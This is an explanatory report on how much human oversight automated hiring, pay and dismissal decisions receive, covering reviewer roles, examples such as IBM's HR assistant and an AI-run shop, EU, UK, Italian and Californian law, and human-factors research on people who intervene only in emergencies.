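# Human oversight of automated employment decisions, and whether people kept only for strategy and emergencies provide it

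## Where people stand in automated hiring and firing

An automated employment decision is one that software makes or largely determines about hiring, pay, discipline, dismissal or access to work. Employers use such software to sort job applications, rate staff and recommend whom to promote or dismiss. They commonly also have a person, the reviewer, check, approve or change what the software decides or recommends. When someone questions the outcome, these employers point to the reviewer as the safeguard.

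Some reviewers look at every case before anything happens to the applicant or employee. Others see only the cases that the software passes to them, and some HR writers and technology companies want this to become the normal arrangement, with people free for strategy and emergencies. The protection a reviewer can offer depends first on which job the employer has assigned.

### The applicant

In hiring, software tends to act early, often before an applicant has spoken to anybody. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asked employers how they automate recruitment, and its *Key findings* describe the stages at which employers use these tools. An applicant may first answer a few yes-or-no questions, which recruiters call "kill questions", such as whether they have the right to work in the UK or hold a required qualification. A wrong answer ends the application.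 The ICO does not count this as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the person.

Later tools score and rank CVs and written applications. They also assess skills and "fit" through behaviour games or psychometric tests, and score written answers to interview questions or transcripts of interviews. Some evaluate the language, tone and content of an applicant's speech on video to predict a personality type, though the ICO saw no employer using biometric data to detect emotions.

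One of the ICO's examples shows why employers automate these stages. A company receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places, and it tests everyone who meets the basic requirements for personality traits it considers desirable in the role. At five minutes an application, a single recruiter would need 833 hours to read them all, or nearly five months of full-time work. The company would still reject 99 in every 100 applicants, and rejections are the decisions an employer has least reason to spend time on. Employers told the ICO that automation shortened hiring and improved retention, but the ICO studied their processes and not their outcomes, so these remain the employers' own claims.

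Ranking can have the same effect as filtering. Chief Talent Officer, a trade publication, describes a hypothetical vacancy with 600 applicants, in which a screening tool marks 450 as weak matches and removes them from the hiring manager's queue. The manager reads the other 150 applications, interviews eight people and makes an offer, so a person chooses the new employee even though nobody has considered three-quarters of the applicants.

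Employers may never have chosen that arrangement. The same article describes four levels of software influence: a tool can *assist* with a task, *inform* a judgement, *recommend* an action, or *determine* the result, in which case its output takes effect unless someone steps in. A tool may begin by summarising CVs and then start to rank them. Somebody sets a cutoff so that busy recruiters see only the top quarter, and later the cutoff begins to trigger rejection emails. Each change is made in the tool's configuration, and nobody ever approves the move from informing to determining. The article cites a 2022 survey by SHRM, the American HR association, in which 64% of HR professionals said that their tools automatically filtered out unqualified applicants. Of the organisations using such tools, 19% said the tools had overlooked or excluded qualified people. The 19% figure is probably too low,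 because employers can report only the mistakes they notice, and recruiters don't see the applicants who were filtered out.

### The employee

Once people are hired, software affects them mostly through their managers. At IBM, an AI tool recommends salary increases based on an employee's skills, the scarcity of those skills, and time in the role. The manager decides how much to give, according to Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's chief human resources officer, in *The CHRO's guide to AI in HR*.

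Many managers seem to have turned to AI without much preparation. In a survey by Resume Builder, a career website, around 60% of managers relied on AI for decisions about their direct reports (Fortune, 2025). Of those managers, 78% used it to determine raises, 77% promotions, 66% layoffs and 64% terminations. Only about 32% had received formal training in managing people with AI ethically. The survey gives an idea of how widely managers consult these tools, but it is a poor guide to how much the tools decide, because "using AI" for a termination could mean following a ranking or asking a chatbot to tidy up a letter.

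Michael Ioffe, chief executive of the vendor Arist, predicts in Tech Times UK's *AI Is Coming for More Than Your Job* (2026) that AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) could recommend layoffs within years, with executives keeping the final decision. For people who find work through an app, the closest equivalent to dismissal is deactivation, in which the platform blocks a worker's account and so ends or suspends their access to work.

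In a small experiment, the AI safety startup Andon Labs gave an agent named Luna a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, $100,000 and an instruction to make a profit. The agent advertised jobs, invited 20 candidates to phone interviews and made several offers, some within minutes. The founders told Good Morning America that they only observed the hiring. One worker later came in late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the agent had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it until the lab asked it to search its records and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* adds that the agent first recommended a formal warning, then recommended dismissal after a member of staff prompted it further. People at the lab, which formally employs the shop's workers, reviewed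 the recommendation and carried it out.

### Five positions a person can hold

The phrase "a human makes the final decision" could describe nearly all of these cases, so it helps to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

| Position | What the person does | What takes effect without them |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding with advice | Frames the question, consults the software, decides | Nothing |
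| Approving each output (in the loop) | Accepts or rejects every recommendation before it applies | Nothing |
| Watching and intervening (on the loop) | Monitors the running system and steps in when needed | Everything they do not stop |
| Hearing appeals | Looks again at a decision that someone has contested | Every decision that nobody contests |
| Setting policy only | Chooses the aims, criteria and thresholds | Every individual decision |

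The management framework *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026) calls its first position "Centaur", in which the person directs the work and keeps final authority while the software contributes analysis or challenge. Research on human oversight distinguishes between people in, on and out of the loop. Kaya and Bogers (2026) explain in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that a person in the loop influences every decision cycle of the system, while a person on the loop supervises and intervenes only as needed. People out of the loop have no part in the operation, which suits collision detection because human reactions are too slow. Kaya and Bogers study Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, and class its recruiters as in the loop. The recruiters can assess or skip a list of recommended candidates, then search for more by hand, and they are responsible for the set of people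 they contact.

The ICO found that many employers let applicants contest a decision and have a person review it. But an appeal helps only those who use it, and most of the privacy notices the ICO read were too vague to tell applicants how automation had affected them. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) defends a policy-setting role for people, arguing that they can delegate execution, checking and routine decisions as long as they keep the authority to set and revise the purposes and standards that govern the system.

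Employers and vendors do not use these labels consistently. The HR software vendor inFeedo uses "human in the loop" both for approving outputs before they take effect and for stepping in on unusual cases, although people never see most decisions under the second arrangement. The meaning of "human in command" varies even more. Workday, a large supplier of HR software, uses it to mean that people make the final call on any decision with material consequences for someone, and its guidance would let AI screen candidates but not reject them on its own. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, reserves the phrase for "strategic or unexpected situations" in which routine procedures no longer suffice. An employer could use the same term for either arrangement. Whether the arrangement is lawful depends on legal tests, not on the label.

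### The crisis-judgement role

Some now propose a "crisis-judgement role" for people in personnel work, in which they take no part in routine decisions and the organisation keeps them for strategy, exceptions and emergencies. The infrastructure paper's version of "human in command" comes closest to this. Neither HR writers nor researchers use "crisis-judgement role" in a settled sense. The opposite arrangement is routine review, in which a reviewer looks at every decision before it takes effect.

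People in this role set policy and must respond when called. The role needs an escalation trigger, a rule or signal that sends a case from the software to a person, because without one they would only set policy. The trigger might be a complaint, a low confidence score or a sum of money. For example, Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases at the San Francisco shop.

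HR writers have begun to recommend a very similar arrangement. The Khaleej Times column *AI won't replace HR. It will redesign it* (2026) looks forward to systems that identify when something needs a person "rather than expecting humans to review everything", and to a smaller department in which specialists take the difficult cases. TMI, which publishes guidance on talent management, advises employers to give repeatable, rules-based work to AI and keep people for decisions that involve judgement or relationships. Lin (2026), in *AI Organizations Without Managers*, goes further and would transfer managers' coordinating work to an AI layer, leaving people to judge ambiguous situations, be accountable for outcomes, and provide empathy.

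Much depends on which work counts as routine. Answering a question about annual leave clearly does, but HRD's *Where AI will and will not replace HR management* also lists moving candidates through parts of the recruitment process among the "transactional" work that AI is replacing. To a company with 10,000 applications, a rejection is a transaction, though the applicant may not see it that way.

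### IBM's HR assistant

IBM offers the best-documented working example, though it is easy to misjudge what the example covers. Its assistant, AskHR, began as a chatbot that answered employees' questions. Few employees used it while they could still phone or email someone, so in 2018 IBM closed the HR phone line and email address and withdrew dedicated HR support from 21,000 first-line managers. Satisfaction with HR, on a scale from −100 to +100, fell from +19 to −35. IBM says it has since risen to +74.

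IBM's *Embracing the future of HR by becoming an AI-first enterprise* reports that AskHR handled more than 11.5 million interactions in 2024 and that 94% of them stayed within the tool, a figure that others repeat. The other 6% went to an HR specialist, which would be about 690,000 referrals in a year. IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI* calls the 94% a "containment rate of common questions", while IBM's marketing page *watsonx Orchestrate handles 94% of our common HR tasks* describes it as a 94% cut in HR workloads. Containment is the narrowest of these claims and the one that the numbers support. It means that a conversation ended inside the tool, which can happen even if the answer was wrong or the employee gave up.

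These interactions also do not decide anyone's employment. Employees ask where to find a payslip or what the sickness policy is, and managers use the assistant to process transfers and pay changes. According to HRM Asia's *IBM CHRO*, when a manager asks about a low-performing employee, the assistant may pass the conversation to an expert in learning plans, which is a real escalation trigger on a sensitive subject. IBM is more cautious about employment decisions than those who cite it. LaMoreaux writes that people are always the final decision makers, and that the company does not use AI to screen candidates because an algorithm might reject those from non-traditional backgrounds. AskHR is good evidence that a large employer can run an HR help desk with people held in reserve, but it provides very little evidence about dismissals.

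### The case for fewer reviews

There is still a serious case for keeping people only for strategy and emergencies, and volume is one of the arguments for it. Without the software, some applications would still go unread, and someone or something would still have to decide which. Jobindex's recruiters view an average of 106 CVs for each vacancy, from a database of more than 180,000.

Human selection is also inconsistent. Kaya and Bogers review studies in which recruiters judged otherwise identical CVs differently depending on the sex or ethnicity the name suggested. Software does not tire, as Tank (2026) points out in *How to Know When to Let AI Do a Job*, and it can apply the same criteria to every résumé. But consistency helps only if the criteria are good. A tool that misreads career gaps left by caring for children will misread all of them, and the people it filters out will not be there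 to reveal the pattern.

The better argument for leaving easy cases to software is that reviewers have limited attention. A reviewer with hundreds of approvals to get through can give each only a few seconds, whereas a specialist with five hard cases has time to investigate. If the software settles the easy cases correctly, the employer gets more human judgement on the cases that need it.

The arrangement also depends on the software identifying which cases are hard. The business school IMD observes that an algorithm cannot anticipate every situation in which applying its logic will cause outrage or legal liability, and a system that does not identify such a situation has no basis for escalating it. Some analysts reject the arrangement on other grounds. When UNLEASH (2026), an HR publication, asked several of them which HR process they would leave entirely to AI, one said none, because AI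 can share the work but not the accountability.

### How a reviewer can fail

Routine review has its own weaknesses. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to overlook what the software fails to flag, despite evidence that should lead to a different decision. For example, a recruiter might reject an applicant whose CV meets every requirement because the software gave it a low score. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. After one bad hire from the top of the software's list, a manager might ignore its rankings for good and choose worse candidates by instinct.

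Rubber-stamping means approving the software's output without considering whether it is right. The blog post *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater* (2026) describes a system prompting a manager to approve an employee's move to a senior role. She has nine other approvals waiting and a call in seven minutes, and she can't easily see why the software discounted a recent certification. She clicks approve, and the system logs a human decision. The scene is an illustration, not evidence, but it shows how rubber-stamping differs from trusting the software too much. The recruiter with the low score weighed the case and gave the software too much credit, whereas this manager never weighed it. Better training might help the recruiter, but the manager needs time and information.

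People in a crisis-judgement role don't have to work through a queue of approvals, but they depend on something to alert them when they are needed. At the San Francisco shop, the agent did not notice the pattern of lateness, so the case came up only when a member of staff raised it. The people who then reviewed it moved the recommendation from a warning towards dismissal. This was one shop, run by a lab that looks for failures, so it cannot represent ordinary employers. It does show that "human oversight" covers two questions that are often treated as one, namely whether the cases that need a person reach one, and whether that person then changes the decisions that are wrong.

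## What the law counts as human involvement

Several laws restrict decisions that software makes alone, and an employer who can show that a person was involved avoids those restrictions. Employers therefore have a reason to describe any human contact with a case as a human decision, and lawmakers and regulators have had to specify what kind of contact is enough.

Italy and California require a person to take part before a dismissal. The UK lets software decide alone in many cases, provided that the person affected can have someone review the result. The EU's AI Act regulates the system as a whole and requires employers to appoint people who can supervise it. These rules overlap, so a delivery platform in Milan could fall under the first four in the table at once.

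| Rule | Decisions covered | What a person must do | Date of effect | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Take a real part in the decision, unless an exception applies | 25 May 2018 | Fine of up to €20m or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of AI in recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and the evaluation of workers | Supervise the system, with the competence and authority to override or stop it | 2 December 2027 for employment | Fine of up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover |
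| EU: Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Automated decisions about people who work through platforms | Take every decision to restrict, suspend or end an account; review other decisions on request | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | National penalties, with fines up to the GDPR maximum |
| Italy: Legislative Decree 179/2026, Article 41 | Final decisions on hiring, changes to employment, discipline, performance and dismissal, but not candidate selection | Make an effective and independent decision | 23 October 2026 | The decision is void |
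| UK: UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Influence the decision before it applies, or intervene when the affected person asks | 5 February 2026 | Fine of up to £17.5m or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| California: SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Corroborate the software's output if the employer relies primarily on it | 1 July 2027 | Civil penalty of $500 per violation, and possible court orders |

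### The EU's ban on decisions by software alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way (reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*). A dismissal has a legal effect because it ends a contract. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* lists a rejected job application and a loss of income among similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if an applicant doesn't object.

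There are three exceptions. An employer may leave a decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the employer must also let the person obtain human intervention, express their own view and contest the result.

Consent is a weak basis in employment, because people who need a job or want to keep one can rarely refuse freely. The contract exception is more useful, at least in hiring. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that automated decisions may be necessary to draw up a shortlist when, for example, a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically find suitable candidates without an automated first sift. Necessity would be much harder to argue for dismissals, because an employer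 that has been able to manage someone can normally find the time to consider whether to dismiss them.

The GDPR does not define "solely". According to the same guidelines, an employer cannot avoid the article through token human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. National Law Review likewise concludes that routine approval of a system's recommendations is unlikely to be enough.

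In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million, almost 2% of the company's worldwide turnover, for suspending drivers automatically, and Uber has appealed, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, has chosen automated recruitment decisions as the subject of its 2027 joint enforcement action, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

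### When a score is already the decision

Employers often argue that their software only produces a score and that a recruiter then decides. In December 2023, the Court of Justice considered a similar argument in a credit case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after she received a poor score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision.

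The court saw that this would leave her without protection. The lender had made the formal decision but could not explain the score, and the agency, which could, claimed to have decided nothing. The court therefore ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

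The ruling plausibly extends to hiring. Suppose a vendor scores applicants and recruiters reject nearly everyone below 60 out of 100. The vendor's score could then count as the decision, even though a recruiter clicks "reject" each time. However, the case was not about employment, and the court did not say how much reliance counts as strong. One sign would be the override rate, the share of the software's outputs that reviewers change. A rate near zero would make it hard to argue that the recruiters decide, but it would not prove that they don't, because recruiters who examine each case carefully will also rarely overrule a very accurate tool.

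### Supervision under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, classes many employment tools as "high-risk". These include tools that filter applications, evaluate candidates, allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, monitor performance, or inform decisions on promotion and dismissal. According to National Law Review, a tool may be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision. Proper human review can therefore take a decision out of the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not take the tool out of the scope of the AI Act.

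Article 14 requires the company that supplies the system to design it so that people can understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the system.

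Neither article requires a person to approve each output before it takes effect. Having someone monitor a running system, with the ability to intervene, may therefore satisfy the AI Act while leaving the decisions "solely automated" under the GDPR. The AI Act duties were originally due to begin in August 2026, but for employment systems they now begin on 2 December 2027.

### Platform workers

The Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, sets a stricter rule for people who find work through a digital platform, whether they are employees or self-employed. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and any other decision that does the worker equivalent harm. The rule has no exception for consent or necessity.

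For other automated decisions, the directive relies on supervision and appeal. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years, with the involvement of workers' representatives. They must also employ enough people to oversee the systems, give them the authority to override decisions, and protect them from dismissal for doing so. No other rule in the table protects the reviewer's job in this way. Frequent overrides can slow an operation down, and an employer might otherwise penalise the reviewer for them.

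Under Article 11, workers can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and then request a review. The platform must reply to that request in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible.

The directive binds EU governments, which had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, so a driver's position depends on the country. If a government has missed the deadline, its drivers generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company and have to rely on the GDPR and existing national law.

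### Void decisions in Italy

Italy has gone further for ordinary employees. Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026 brings Italian law into line with the AI Act and adds rules on employment. According to Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026), Article 41 prohibits employers from relying solely on automated processing for final decisions on hiring, changes to the terms of employment, dismissal, disciplinary measures or performance assessments. A person must make an "effective and independent" decision, and employees cannot waive this requirement. They can also ask for an explanation of how far the AI contributed to the decision and which main parameters it used.

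If an employer breaches the requirement, the decision is void. This gives a dismissed employee a more direct remedy than a fine, which goes to the state and leaves the dismissal standing. It also gives the employer a reason to keep evidence of what the reviewer did, because the validity of the dismissal may depend on it.

The decree excludes recruitment and candidate selection, even when they eliminate a candidate. It requires a person for the final decision to hire but not for earlier rejections. Most applicants are rejected at those earlier stages, so Article 41 gives them very little protection. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to them, since a national decree cannot remove a right that an EU regulation grants.

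### The UK's choice between involvement and safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. She describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

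Under the legislation still titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is now defined as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An employer may take significant decisions this way if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Two restrictions remain. The first covers sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity or trade union membership. If a decision uses such data even in part, an employer may leave it entirely to software only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or the law requires or allows this and there is also a substantial public interest. An employer would find it very hard to meet those conditions for a system that dismisses people partly on the basis of their medical records. The second restriction stops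 employers from using "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance, as their legal basis for solely automated decisions.

Under Article 22D, ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify when there is or is not meaningful human involvement.

#### The regulator's test

The ICO, which became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, asks whether a person can really influence a decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. If the reviewer applies the software's result without considering whether it is appropriate, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* classes the decision as solely automated. The employer must then provide the safeguards for such decisions, even though it has a reviewer.

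The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out the test in more detail. The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limitations, take account of the data behind the decision, and be free to change the outcome. This should happen for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks remain solely automated. Only entering the data doesn't count as involvement either. Employers also have to consider how far a decision depends on profiling (the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone), because reviewers can find a profile difficult to explain or challenge.

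The ICO's examples show that the reviewer does not have to gather all the evidence themselves. In one, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The manager's review counts as meaningful involvement. In another, an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets their pay for each shift without anyone reviewing it, which makes the decision solely automated.

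A hiring tool may rank every candidate without making the decision, provided that the recruiter reviews all the scores and responses, including those of low-scoring candidates, and weighs them against other material such as CVs before deciding. The ICO found that employers often claimed this kind of involvement when their managers barely looked at low-scoring candidates.

#### Why configuring the system does not count

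The ICO does not count choosing the criteria and setting the weights as human involvement in a decision. An employer's staff do this design work long before the software makes any decision about a particular person, so they cannot alter that person's result.

Article 22A concerns involvement in taking "the decision", which means the decision about a particular applicant. Designers influence the system in general, but they have never seen the applicant whose career gap the model misreads. The employer's argument still has some merit, because a reviewer with a long queue may affect hardly any outcomes, while whoever sets a threshold may affect thousands. *The Ineliminable Anchor* defends a policy-setting role of this kind.

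Applying a cutoff of 60 to a "fit" score is an automated decision, even if a person chose the number, because the software must first evaluate each applicant to produce the score. That evaluation distinguishes the cutoff from the fixed rules that the ICO does not count as automated decisions.

#### The guidance is still a draft

The ICO says it consulted on this guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version would follow in the summer, but on 13 November the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The details could therefore change, but the core of the test probably won't, because the ICO had already rejected token involvement under the old Article 22 and Parliament has now put the word "meaningful" into the legislation.

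A statutory code of practice will follow, but Mondaq does not expect it to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, so it will carry more legal weight than the guidance.

### "Solely" and "primarily" in California

California's legislature first tried to regulate these decisions in 2025 with SB 7, nicknamed the "No Robo Bosses Act". The bill covered hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, and would have required employers to tell workers in advance that they used such systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. HR Dive reported that he shared the concern about unregulated decisions but objected that the bill imposed "unfocused" notification duties on businesses that used even innocuous tools, and that it did not directly address misuse. He also thought its restrictions were too broad and might deprive employers of a way to reward good performance,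 and he expected forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency to address some of the same problems.

Newsom signed a narrower successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. National Law Review describes California as the first US state to require meaningful human oversight of certain AI-assisted employment decisions. The law covers only the discipline and termination of employees. Successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a protection against deactivation for workers who were not employees. They also removed a clause that would have let workers bring their own claims for damages.

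The final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), treats an employer differently according to how much it relied on the software:

- An employer may not rely *solely* on the software to discipline or dismiss someone.
- If it relies *primarily* on the software's output, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must give the employee a written notice.
- If the output was a lesser factor, neither duty applies.

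The law defines neither "primarily" nor "solely". Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* likewise criticized SB 7 for giving no clear guidance on when "primarily" becomes "solely". The point at which reliance becomes "primary" matters as much, because an employer that persuades a court that the score was only one factor among several has no duty to corroborate it. To limit this, once someone shows that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the law requires the employer to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the rules.

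That clause shifts the burden for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although the rest of the law now covers discipline and termination. The wording is presumably left over from the version that protected platform workers. An employer could argue that the clause doesn't apply to a dismissal, but a court might well reject that literal reading because the end of the same sentence refers to a "termination decision".

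#### What corroboration requires

Corroborating a decision means finding support for it. An earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information, according to the California Legislature's analysis in *SB 947*. The final law lets the reviewer use either other relevant information or the data behind the software's output.

The source a reviewer uses can determine whether they discover a mistake. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing an employee for slow work, but the employee's scanner was broken for half of the month. The law permits a reviewer to check the score against the scanner records or to ask the supervisor. The records will agree with the score, but a reviewer who asks the supervisor may learn that the scanner was broken.

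CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) says a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. This is sensible advice for a cautious employer, but the statute lists those sources only as examples of what corroborating information "may include".

The law bars the employer from using an output for the decision if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer cannot corroborate it. But the law sets no standard for the reviewer's training, authority or time, all of which affect whether they will ever find a fault in the output.

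The notice must tell the employee that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output. It must also name a contact and explain the employee's right to a description of the data used. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a penalty of $500 per violation. Unionised employers may be exempt if their collective agreement explicitly waives the law and protects workers against algorithmic management.

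California's SB 947 does not cover job applicants. The state's anti-discrimination rules on automated systems, which CDF Labor Law dates to 1 October 2025, give them some protection, and SB 947 leaves the privacy agency's separate rules on automated decisions in place.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act instead let employers use software for significant decisions but gave people a right to appeal adverse ones, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators later postponed the act to June 2026, and National Law Review reports that the state has continued to refine its rules, so the 2024 wording is not a reliable guide to what Colorado employers must do now.

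### Where a crisis-judgement role is lawful

None of these laws specifically prohibits reserving human judgement for crises, and they don't cover many HR tasks. For example, IBM's AskHR makes no significant decision about anyone when it answers a question about payslips.

Employers have a problem when the "routine" decisions they automate include ones that significantly affect people. Having people work on strategy does not solve it, because the ICO would class that work as design. Keeping people ready for emergencies does not solve it either, because they have not considered the cases that never reach them. Decisions that the system escalates and someone properly reviews before they apply have meaningful human involvement, but the rest are solely automated.

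Under the GDPR, the employer then needs an exception for each kind of decision it leaves to the software. It may have one for the first sift of a very large pool of applicants, though it must still offer human intervention to those who ask. It is unlikely to have one for dismissals. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the employer may not be able to rely on a specialist's involvement even in escalated cases if the software sends the specialist its score and the specialist nearly always follows it.

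The AI Act is less strict because it accepts supervision of a running system. But the employer must assign that supervision to someone, and the system must allow them to monitor it for anomalies. People who spend their time on strategy and wait for the software to alert them may have the authority to stop it, but they are not monitoring it. The employer could appoint others to monitor it, but the crisis-judgement role was supposed to make that job unnecessary.

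Under the directive, platforms cannot keep people only for strategy and emergencies when a worker could lose access to an account. Software may flag a driver for suspected fraud, but a person must decide whether to suspend the account, even temporarily. A platform could send every suspension to a person and leave job allocation to the software. Its staff would then review suspensions routinely but handle only strategy and emergencies in job allocation.

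Italian employers could do the same with dismissals and disciplinary measures, which are usually few enough for someone to consider each one. Performance assessments are a greater obstacle because they are frequent and repetitive. That makes them well suited to automation, but Article 41 still requires a person to decide every one. The decree allows the role in candidate selection, subject to the GDPR.

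Keeping people only for strategy and emergencies will conflict with California's SB 947 from July 2027 if software alone disciplines or dismisses employees. An employer that relies primarily on the software could comply by sending each of these cases to a reviewer for corroboration, which might take only a few minutes. SB 947 does not stop the employer from leaving hiring, pay and promotion to the software.

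Employers have the most legal freedom to keep people only for strategy and emergencies in the UK. An employer can let software decide alone if it avoids sensitive data, uses a permitted legal basis and puts the Article 22C safeguards in place. The ICO treats this as a legitimate choice, but the employer must tell people how it uses automation and can't claim that a person reviews each decision. Separately from data protection law, employment tribunals normally expect an employer to investigate alleged misconduct and meet the employee before dismissing them, which software could not do alone.

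The safeguards also mean that the employer can no longer decide alone which cases are exceptional, because anyone who receives a significant automated decision can ask for a person to intervene. The company with 10,000 applications for 100 places would reject about 9,900 applicants, each of whom would have that right. If 5% of them used it, the specialists would have 495 cases. They would review each one after the software had already decided, with no experience of ordinary cases to compare it with.

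## Why people who step in only for emergencies tend to do it badly

Plant operators and airline pilots took on a similar role decades ago. The machinery ran itself in normal conditions, and they stood by to take over when something went wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined how well people do this job. The studies below do not cover hiring or dismissal, so they can explain why it is difficult to exercise judgement only in a crisis, but not how often an HR specialist would fail at it.

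### The work that automation leaves behind

The classic explanation comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which draws mainly on process industries such as chemical manufacturing. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, including handling rare and unexpected faults. They also lose the routine work that taught them how the plant behaves, so they have had less practice when a fault occurs and they need more skill than usual.

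Bainbridge thought monitoring an automated process was one of the worst kinds of job, because it is boring and carries a lot of responsibility but gives people no chance to gain or keep the skills they need to handle it. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.

To step in successfully, a person has to notice the fault, work out what is going on, and still have the skill to correct it. All three become harder when the system normally runs without that person.

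### Noticing the fault

Bainbridge concluded from experiments on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Better automation makes this worse, because people have little to see and little reason to look when a system seldom fails. Some plants tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

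If people cannot watch for rare faults, an industrial plant needs an automatic alarm. Somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working, but operators will not check it properly if it has worked well for a long time. An escalation trigger in an HR system has the same weakness. A month without referrals could mean either that the software made no serious mistakes or that the trigger missed some.

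Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank starts to leak and the controller opens the inlet valve further to keep the level steady. The operator sees a normal level until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A ranking tool's failures are not obvious, because it produces a full shortlist even when it has discarded the best applicants.

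She also saw a difficulty in asking a person to check decisions that the employer has automated because the computer makes them better. The person cannot redo the computer's calculations as fast, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A recruiter can tell that a shortlist contains plausible candidates, but learns nothing from it about the people left out.

### Working out what is going on

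Someone who notices a fault still needs situation awareness, an understanding of what the system is doing and what will probably happen next. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. By the time they took control, they had already made predictions and decisions they could use later. An operator called in by an alarm has to act without that preparation.

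Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem, automated the task and then failed. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since following someone else's decision takes less thought than making one.

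That explanation also counts against routine review, because a reviewer who reads a recommendation and approves it may be just as passive. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate arrangements in which a person keeps part of the task, which researchers have explored partly to avoid this problem. In the crisis-judgement role, by contrast, the person does no part of ordinary cases.

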